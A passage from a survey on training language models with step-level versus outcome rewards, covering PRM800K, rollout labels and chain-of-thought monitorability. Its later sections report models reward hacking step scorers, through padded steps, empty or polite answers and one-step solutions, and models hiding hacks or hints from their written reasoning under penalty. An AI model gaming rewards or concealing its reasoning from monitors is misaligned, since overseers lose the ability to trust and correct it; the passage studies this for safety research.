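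Keeping only the words that several people marked removes errors if disagreement comes from carelessness, but if people chose different good reasons, it discards evidence and trains the model to ignore it. The hate speech models did better with every marked word than with only the unanimously marked ones, which suggests that losing evidence can do more harm than keeping errors.

Repeating an item can help detect carelessness, since an annotator who gives different reasons on different days may be choosing haphazardly. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a project in which three annotators checked about a hundred claims over several weeks and saw three of the first claims again at the end. Three repeats are too few to estimate consistency precisely. An annotator choosing among six good reasons might also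 pick different ones each time without being careless.

Another way to tell a considered answer from a slip is to ask for more than a label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collects a label, a written reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6 for each item. One item gives a sentence describing a picture of a little girl running on the beach and asks whether the picture shows a two-year-old. "Neutral, because the sentence doesn't give her age" is a considered answer. A different label with low confidence and no relevant reason is more likely to be a slip.

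The reviewers in the web page study point to a third check, which is to ask whether a reason supports the label instead of whether two people chose the same reason. A reviewer could accept both "people standing" and "a line outside". Checking only whether reasons match is less dependable. McDonnell and colleagues raised accuracy from 92% to 96% by discarding judgments whose excerpts didn't resemble anyone else's. But when *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) applied the same filters to a larger collection, with about 25,000 judgments, accuracy fell.

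Matching highlights can also differ in meaning. When Sullivan and colleagues asked for evidence on both sides, about three quarters of the people in two groups marked the same word as support for both verdicts at least once. In "not very interesting", for instance, the whole phrase is criticism but "interesting" alone is praise. A classifier that gives each word a fixed weight, like the one from 2007, could wrongly learn from a correct highlight of the whole phrase that "interesting" is a sign of criticism.

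### Paying people to check steps

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels, by having people check model-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At first, labellers saw several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were wrong. This was slow, as labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, and some solutions kept adding true statements without getting closer to an answer. Only about 5% of the labels come from this phase.

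For the rest, the researchers generated complete solutions in advance and ended the task at the first wrong step. In each of ten rounds, labellers saw solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model had scored highly, and the researchers then retrained the model on the new labels. Every such solution contains at least one mistake that the reward model missed. In a simulation with a large reward model in place of the labellers, a similar selection method needed about 2.6 times fewer labels than random selection.

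Only 13% of the solutions in these rounds reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution usually starts with correct steps. Labellers knew the right final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They could also use it to tell when to look for a mistake, so they might be less accurate on problems without a known answer.

Before starting these rounds, each labeller took a 30-question test and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers added more test questions during the work and removed labellers whose work quality slipped too far. They collected 1,085,590 labels and excluded about a quarter from training, because those labels came from test questions or the labeller had been unable to finish the task.

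The 75% is an entry requirement and doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished collection. Small error rates also add up over a solution. If a labeller judges each step correctly 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of labelling a correct ten-step solution without a mistake is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. Labelling stops at the first step marked wrong, so wrongly rejecting step 3 also leaves the seven correct steps after it unlabelled.

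Step labels should avoid one cause of disagreement over highlights, because labellers answer the same question about each step until they find a mistake, rather than choosing a few reasons from many. Even so, careful labellers who find the same flaw can differ on which step is the first mistake. For example, a model might try to solve $x^2 = 3x$ by dividing both sides by $x$, writing $x = 3$, and then concluding that this is the only solution. One labeller may reject the division because $x$ could be zero. Another may accept it as a way to find one solution and reject only the conclusion.

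The break-even calculation for step labels depends on how the solution would otherwise be labeled. Lightman and colleagues argue that when no final answer is easy to check, people have to look for a solution's first mistake to decide whether it is correct. Marking that mistake then costs little extra, and $k$ is close to 1, as it was for the experienced workers who pasted in an excerpt. When a program can check the answer, outcome labels are almost free. Human step labels are then worth paying for only if they teach the model something it could not learn from a very large number of outcomes.

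### Replacing people with rollouts

A cheaper way to label steps is to let a model finish the solution many times from each step. These continuations are called rollouts. The estimated value of step $t$ is the share of them that reach the right answer:

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{\text{rollouts from step } t \text{ with the right answer}}{\text{all rollouts from step } t}$$

Suppose a model makes a mistake in the problem about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. A program generates eight rollouts after each step and counts how many end with the correct answer, 11.

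| Step | Rollouts that reach 11 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Roger starts with 5 balls. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Two cans of three make 5 balls. | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 5 + 5 = 10, so he has 10. | 0 of 8 | 0.00 |

The value drops at the second step, which is where the mistake is. The program needs only the right answer, so no person has to read the solution, but the rollouts take extra computing. For a ten-step solution, eight rollouts from each of the first nine steps come to about 360 further steps, or as much text as 36 new solutions.

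One rollout recovered from the mistake by recalculating the cans as six balls. If a developer counts a step as sound whenever at least one rollout succeeds, the false second step gets a positive label. A stricter rule, such as requiring half the rollouts to succeed, correctly labels the step unsound, but on a hard problem it also rejects many correct steps, because the model usually fails even after a good start.

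More rollouts do not solve this. Suppose that the model succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step in a hard problem, and also recovers 10% of the time from a false step in an easy one. Under the rule that one success is enough, the chance of a wrong label is as follows:

| Rollouts per step | Correct step labelled wrong | False step labelled sound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 57% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

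The first column is $0.9^n$ for $n$ rollouts and the second is $1 - 0.9^n$, so extra rollouts reduce one error by as much as they increase the other. Labeling each step with its share of successful rollouts avoids choosing a threshold, but both steps then get a value near 0.1. Rollouts measure how likely a particular model is to reach the answer from a step, not whether the step is true. A stronger model would finish more hard problems and recover from more mistakes, so the same step could get a different label from each model.

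When people and rollouts disagree about a step, the cause is not necessarily careless labeling. Rollout labels may be what a developer wants for choosing promising attempts, but they are a poor substitute for a person's judgment when the aim is to discourage false reasoning, because a false step can get a good label if the model often repairs it later. Having a person or another model read the step would catch some of these cases, but rollouts were meant to avoid that reading.

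### Prediction: step labels pay where someone has to read the solution anyway

The argument about how much work it takes to find a first mistake comes from Lightman and colleagues, and the rest of this prediction is inference. When no program can check the answer, human step labels should be a good use of annotators' time, because labellers have to read the reasoning anyway and may judge the whole solution more accurately if they must locate the mistake. When answers are checkable, human labels should be hard to justify by accuracy alone. Labellers should agree about false steps more often than annotators agree about highlights, but less often when they must judge whether a step is reasonable or useful. Rollout labels should be wrong mostly on correct steps in hard problems and on mistakes that the model can repair, and these errors should persist however many rollouts developers generate.

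To test this, researchers could give two groups the same solutions without final answers. Both groups would judge whether each solution is correct, and one would also mark the first mistake. The researchers could time both groups, compare their verdicts with experts' verdicts, and have a third group decide whether each disagreement about a step was an error or a defensible alternative. The prediction about cost would be wrong if marking the mistake took about twice as long and didn't make the verdicts more accurate. The prediction about agreement would be wrong if people agreed on which steps were false no better than on which words to highlight.

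## Scoring individual reasoning steps

Human-written step labels are expensive, and labels that a program estimates from rollouts are often wrong. Developers use both kinds of labels to train process reward models, which can score new solutions without more annotation. These models have worked well for choosing among finished solutions, but training a model to earn high step scores has repeatedly led to reward hacking.

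### One solution scored two ways

A process reward model is usually a language model that reads a problem and the first $t$ steps of a solution, then gives a probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\big[\,y_t\log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the label for step $t$ is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". An outcome reward model can have the same design, but every step of a solution gets the same label, which records only whether the final answer was right.

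Suppose a bag holds 16 red marbles and 48 blue ones, and the task is to find the probability of drawing a red one. Both solutions in the table reach the right answer, 1/4, but one gets there by crossing out the 6s in 16/64. The step scores are invented.

| | Sound solution | Score | Lucky solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | There are 16 + 48 = 64 marbles. | 0.98 | There are 16 + 48 = 64 marbles. | 0.98 |
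| Step 2 | The chance is 16/64. | 0.97 | The chance is 16/64. | 0.97 |
| Step 3 | Dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4. | 0.96 | Crossing out both 6s gives 1/4. | 0.10 |
| Product of step scores | | 0.91 | | 0.10 |
| Sum of step scores | | 2.91 | | 2.05 |
| Outcome reward | | 1 | | 1 |

The outcome reward cannot distinguish the two solutions. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. This slightly favors short solutions, since thirty steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.55. Using the lowest step score avoids this bias, but it made little difference in their tests.

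A developer chooses among sampled solutions by scoring them all and keeping the best. Uesato and colleagues used a variant that adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, selects the answer with the highest total, and outputs the best-scoring solution that reaches it.

In reinforcement learning, the step scores become rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_T$. The usual method credits each step with its own reward and all later ones:

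$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Under outcome supervision, only the last reward can differ from zero, so every step in a solution gets the same credit. Step rewards give more precise credit, but adding them up creates an incentive to write more steps. If the lucky solution included two extra statements that were true but useless, each scored at 0.98, its sum would rise to 4.01, above the sound solution's 2.91.

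### Similar answers, different reasoning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first full comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using grade-school math word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers reached with at least one wrong step. People judged the steps for 200 problems per model.

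For outcome supervision, the model saw five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it imitated human-written solutions. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
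| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Imitation of human steps | Outcome reward model | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Imitation of human steps | Process reward model | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Imitating human steps hardly changed how often the model was right, but it made mistakes much less common in the reasoning behind right answers. This fits the earlier prediction that supervising the text improves the text more than the answers. Imitation also needed hundreds of tokens of human text per question, compared with one to four for a final answer. The trace error rates are rough, though. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% counting only mistakes that both raters found, and 31.7% counting mistakes that either rater found. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions out of 200.

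The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model, although it was trained without labels for individual steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

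They also used both scorers in reinforcement learning. With the process reward model, they generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there, then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. When they started from the model that had imitated human steps, this gave a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%. Training with the outcome reward model gave 12.7% and 3.4%.

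On unfamiliar pre-algebra problems, all the models had final-answer error rates between 60% and 70%, with no clear trend by type of supervision. This counts against the prediction that process supervision would help most on new kinds of problems.

### Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions

Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on only 1,560 annotated solutions. Lightman and colleagues had about 75,000, a stronger base model (GPT-4) and harder problems. They generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and used a reward model to pick one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest problems, more solutions made the outcome reward model slightly worse, because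 they included more wrong solutions that it could score above the correct ones.

That comparison was not controlled, because the outcome model had learned from about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while people had labelled mainly solutions that were convincing but wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model labelled solutions instead of people. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels: one for each step up to the first mistake, one for whether all the steps passed, and one based on the final answer.

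Step labels worked best at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, ahead of final-answer checks, because they reject solutions that are right by luck. The gap between the top two is the most informative result, since both kinds of label came from the same judgments and differed only in whether they located the mistake.

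Over the range tested, this advantage did not shrink as labelled outcomes accumulated, contrary to the earlier prediction. Lightman and colleagues interpret the trend as showing that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better when there is more of it. The advantage may have persisted because the problems were hard and most attempts failed. The prediction could still hold on easier problems or with far more labelled outcomes.

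The 2.6-fold saving from labelling convincing wrong solutions also comes from these small-scale experiments. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the wrong solutions it scored highest made up 80% of the training set. Retraining the small model during the process should have helped further, but it was unstable and brought no improvement.

The process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen. The rate was 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. Most of the process model's advantage came from calculus, chemistry and physics. It led by only 4 points, or three to four questions, on the mathematics competition problems.

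### Process supervision as a safety measure

Researchers have proposed supervising steps to prevent gaming as well as to improve accuracy. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organization Ought, argues that developers cannot fully specify what they want from an outcome, so they have to use measures that don't completely distinguish results that seem good from results that are good. A capable enough system will raise those measures in whatever way is easiest, which may include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people instead approve each step because they understand why it is the right thing to do, there is no outcome measure to game.

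They also argue on practical grounds that people can supervise only the process in long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, because the outcome arrives too late or not at all. Their example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements, which a person can break into judgments about whether each study is relevant and well designed.

Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on its results will almost always do best on any single measure, as it did in computer vision and language processing. They hope process-based systems could stay process-based by rejecting changes that make their parts harder to understand. One reader objected that the people who maintain such a system would face strong pressure to optimize for results anyway.

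Uesato and colleagues argue more specifically that an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, later changes in their preferences do not affect the reward for the action that caused them. This protection fails under the formula for $G_t$ above, because an early action that makes later ratings more generous earns credit for them. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by treating each step as a separate episode, but a system that adds up step rewards would bring back the incentive to change users' preferences.

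Lightman and colleagues add that safer methods often reduce performance, which discourages developers from adopting them, but that process supervision improved it. They showed this improvement only for choosing among finished solutions.

### Doing without step rewards

DeepSeek then showed that a model could learn to reason very well without any step rewards. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for avoiding learned rewards: reward hacking, the resources needed to retrain a reward model repeatedly, and the complexity this retraining adds.

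R1-Zero's developers had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, lists their reasons for abandoning these models: outside narrow domains, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". These reasons deserve attention because the team succeeded with a different method. But R1-Zero's success shows only that step rewards were unnecessary on problems with checkable answers, and good ones might still have helped.

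Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, approach the question through theory. Their starting point is that totals can reveal their parts. Suppose that every solution has two steps, first A or B and then C or D, and that a developer sees only the total reward for each combination:

| | then C | then D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

Replacing A with B always lowers the score by 1, and so does replacing C with D. The developer can therefore tell that A and C are the better steps without anyone having scored individual steps.

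In general, a program can look for step rewards whose sums best fit the observed totals. With $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, Jia and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated performance of a new policy (a way of choosing steps) is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward functions. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. Methods that see the reward for every step also need an amount of data that grows with $C$. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, apart from factors that are polynomial in $H$.

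This result applies to chains of thought only if the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function. The polynomial factors can also be large. Because the error grows with $H^{3/2}$, the number of solutions that is enough to guarantee a given error grows with $H^3$, so doubling the length of the solutions multiplies that number by eight.

The coverage condition is the most restrictive, because it requires situations to recur. In the example, step C is the same step whether it follows A or B. For a language model, the situation is the whole text so far, so C after A and C after B are different steps. Suppose the data come from random choices between two options at each of 20 steps. The coverage coefficient $C$ is 2 if the situation depends only on the position in the solution, but about a million if it includes everything written before. Jia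 and colleagues acknowledge this loss when they discuss preference training for language models. The guarantee then provides almost no useful limit for either kind of supervision, so it doesn't settle which one needs fewer solutions in practice.

A further result concerns step rewards from rollouts. A step's advantage is the change in estimated value that it brings. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding advantages leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, whichever policy does the rollouts, whereas rewarding values can lead to a worse one. For example, suppose that a proof can earn partial marks and that rollouts from the start earn 0.6 on average:

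| | Value after step 1 | Value after step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult route, full marks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Easy route, partial marks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Adding up values favors the easy route because it looked promising for longer. If we add up advantages instead, only the final result and the starting value remain, so the route that earns full marks scores higher.

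That cancellation also removes the safety benefit. If the sum of the step rewards always equals the outcome minus a constant, training will favor the same solutions as outcome supervision, including those that reach the right answer by crossing out digits. Such rewards can give earlier feedback on which steps helped, but they cannot favor sound reasoning over reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck.

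### Step rewards in a small model

Direct comparisons of the two rewards in reinforcement learning are still rare. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems, using the reward

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the human-written reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Accuracy is measured on all 1,319 test questions, and the other two columns cover 45 of them. A trace counts as valid if it is logically well formed, and excess length is the average difference in number of steps from the reference.

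| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces (%) | Excess length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 90% process | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 50% process | 57.4 | – | – |
| 10% process | 49.3 | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |

The 10-point accuracy advantage fits the prediction that step labels help most when the model is weak. The training method compares five attempts at each problem and provides no training signal if all five earn the same reward. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all five attempts fail in 77% of cases, so outcome supervision provides no signal in those cases. A process reward can still give a higher reward to the attempt with the most correct steps.

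According to the study's abstract, process rewards led to more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but its table shows the opposite. The model trained only on process rewards had the fewest valid traces and the longest solutions, although it got the most answers right. Its traces often contradicted themselves, which can happen when each step is rewarded separately. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed this with little loss of accuracy. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once, and 22% of 45 questions is ten traces, so the differences may not replicate.

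### Step judgments from outcome labels

A newer method, TIPS, obtains step judgments without being given any step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, have a language model read a problem and a proposed solution, think in writing, label every step and then judge whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that last judgment is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels are not rewarded directly. TIPS relies on the fact that a model can judge the answer more reliably if it first finds the mistakes in the steps.

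They tested TIPS on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. With 3,200 labelled outcomes, TIPS raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on rollouts and a stronger model's judgments scored 78.3. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 without training for the task.

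The fairest comparison is among methods applied to the same model, here the version of the 4-billion-parameter model that does not reason at length by default:

| Training | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| None, only instructions to check each step | 63.8 |
| Step labels from rollouts (SCAN) | 61.7 |
| 197,000 outcome labels, step scores without written reasoning (AutoPSV) | 45.3 |
| 3,200 outcome labels with written reasoning (TIPS) | 77.7 |

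The low score for rollout labels fits the prediction that they don't separate sound steps from steps likely to lead to a right answer. The step scores in *AutoPSV* (2024) likewise estimate the chance of a right answer. But TIPS also lets the model reason before it judges, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. When Fan and colleagues had the model label steps without reasoning first, training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. Part of the gain therefore came from writing out the reasoning, as the prediction about tasks requires.

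Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality. If $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model has computed before it starts writing, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the steps. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before the model writes its reasoning, the uncertainty due to the model's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty that would remain given all the step labels. With an error rate of 10%, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the first and third terms are 1 and 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

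This guarantees less than it may seem to, because a model can provide information about the steps by indicating that there is a mistake somewhere, without being able to locate it. One model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging final answers while its F1 for locating mistakes peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both.

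The method also worked less well on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over many turns. For three models, accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, to between 45% and 49%. An agent often fails because it never takes a necessary action, in which case no visible step is wrong. This result agrees with the prediction that supervising steps helps most when the answer depends on a series of written results.

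Better step judgments do not always lead to better choices. When the reasoning model picked one of eight solutions, it was right 72.8% of the time before TIPS training and 73.3% afterwards, although its F1 had risen by almost 25 points. The eight included a right answer in only 78.1% of cases, so better choices could not have raised accuracy much.

### How training exploits a step scorer

Picking one of 1,860 solutions can only turn up something the model already writes occasionally, but reinforcement learning can make it common.

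One flaw that training exploits is the incentive to add steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models learned to repeat unnecessary steps when each one earned a reward. Its remedy is to cap the reward at a threshold $\eta$ and shift it down:

$$r'_t = \min(r_t,\ \eta) - \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, good steps in the marble problem earn 0 and crossing out the 6s earns −0.8, so padding no longer pays.

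Removing one incentive to exploit a scorer can leave others. *Stop Summation* (2025), which proposes judging a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores, describes three ways models exploited the scorer in its experiments. Some kept thinking and never solved the problem. Others wrote the entire solution as one step, because the way training compared solutions favored those with fewer steps. Others answered "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The scorer's input ends at the current step, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mistake. Adding a reward for verified answers helped.

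For a while, hacking can also look like progress to a developer who watches only the step scores. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a run in which an agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while its process reward kept rising.

Newer scorers have delayed reward hacking but not ended it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) compared training a model against a scorer that had learned from step labels with training against one that had not. With the scorer trained on labels, the model produced empty or nonsensical answers. With the other, hacking began much later, and the model did it by writing a single step. When the researchers tried another scorer, the trivial answers disappeared, but the model put its full solution into one long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

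*Reward Under Attack* (March 2026) cites evidence that process reward models often respond to superficial consistency rather than to whether one step supports the next. *VeriGate* (May 2026) warns against using their scores as the main reward. Together with DeepSeek's experience, these papers suggest that step scores are safer as a supplement to a reward that the model cannot easily fake. This seriously limits the safety argument for process supervision, which applies most strongly where no such reward exists.

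### Valid steps and human-looking steps

"Process supervision" covers rewards for quite different properties. In the marble problem, three versions of the last step all give the right answer:

| Last step | Is it valid? | Do rollouts reach the right answer? | Does its calculation match the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing both numbers by 16 gives 1/4. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crossing out both 6s gives 1/4. | No | Yes | Yes |
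| The chance of blue is 48/64 = 3/4, so the chance of red is 1/4. | Yes | Yes | No |

Rewarding only valid steps would reject the crossed-out digits and accept the detour through the blue marbles. Scoring with rollouts accepts every step. Checking against a reference, as Palandye and colleagues did, accepts the crossed-out digits because the result is right, but rejects part of the detour because the person who wrote the reference never calculated 3/4. A model trained on this last reward learns to solve problems the way that person did, which is what most rationale methods teach.

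Scorers trained on human judgments of correctness come closer to rewarding validity, but they learn what looks correct to a careful reader. Lightman and colleagues show a solution that their scorer wrongly accepted. The problem gives Alice and Bob identical bags, each holding one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one for each color. There are actually ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of Alice's color when he draws, but the mistake sounds reasonable. If the scorer is only used to rank solutions, accepting such a mistake leads to one wrong answer, but if its scores are used as a training reward, they encourage the model to write more steps that are wrong in ways people overlook.

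Developers sometimes deliberately reward reasoning for looking like human writing. R1-Zero mixed languages within its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave its successor, R1, an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, and performance fell slightly. That is a reasonable trade if people need to read the text, but the reward doesn't measure whether the steps are valid.

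The most direct way to reward validity is to have a program check each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (August 2026) argues that a process reward model brings back the weakness that developers removed when they replaced learned outcome rewards with exact checks. It proposes checking each step with a program instead, which requires no step labels. A program can confirm that 48/64 equals 3/4 and reject the crossed-out digits, however convincing the explanation. Programs cannot yet check most steps in a policy analysis or a literature review, the kinds of work for which Stuhlmüller and Byun most wanted process supervision.

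## Rewarding or penalizing what a chain of thought says

Step scores measure whether reasoning is correct. Developers can also reward or penalize a chain of thought for other content, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The effect of these rewards and penalties is easier to judge if we know how often models mention what influenced them when nobody grades the chain of thought.

### How often models mention a hint

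In April 2025, Anthropic measured this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

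Anthropic expected that harder problems would make the model rely more on its written reasoning, and therefore mention hints more often. Outcome supervision on difficult mathematics and programming did at first raise the rate at which the model mentioned hints, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rate then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

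In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Since the reward was for the answer, this shows that models can leave out a shortcut even when nobody penalizes them for mentioning it. The questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, as Anthropic points out, so a model could omit its reason without losing accuracy.

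Newer measurements vary widely. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked at GPQA questions on which a hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. These figures show that low rates are not inevitable, but not that models have improved since 2025, because the models and the judging differ from Anthropic's.

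Much of the newer work measures monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can identify particular aspects of the model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because an incomplete account can still contain the evidence a reader needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

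Outcome supervision can also raise monitorability as a side effect, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). The gains were negligible when training tasks were too hard, and monitorability was consistently lower on harder test tasks. Anthropic also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Difficulty alone evidently doesn't make a model write down what influences its answer.

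### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the chain of thought as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

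If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have seen the count fall by about 10% while hacking actually rose by a quarter. A developer who searched the text for hacking terms would have seen an even larger apparent improvement.

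Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since models often discover more hacks as training continues. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be with another model or a weaker penalty. At the end of training, the penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning remained useful.

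### The case for keeping pressure off the text

The argument for leaving chains of thought ungraded is that they are useful for monitoring and grading could make them less so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Once the reward depends on the text, however, a model may mention cheating less either because it cheats less or because it leaves more of its cheating out. A developer can't tell which from the text, and could end up with as much cheating as before and less evidence of it.

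Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that penalizing a model in training when a monitor flags its chain of thought could make unwanted behavior less visible without eliminating it, and they advised against training reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues recommend more broadly that developers consider how all their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile.

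Training may put pressure on a chain of thought even when developers don't grade it directly. In small experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) found that penalizing a property of the output could also suppress it in the chain of thought. Most developers penalize some outputs, so they may be putting some pressure on the reasoning unintentionally.

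The harm doesn't always occur, though. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded after investigating that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The amount of pressure may explain the difference from Google's run, but nobody has varied it systematically in these cases.

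### Rewarding text that predicts the output

All these examples involve rewards for what the text says or how it looks. A reward can instead depend on how closely the text is connected to what the model does next. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to increase the conditional mutual information

$$I(O;Z\mid X)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the output. This is the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, they have the model write $n$ responses to the same prompt and give response $i$ the reward

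$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i}$$

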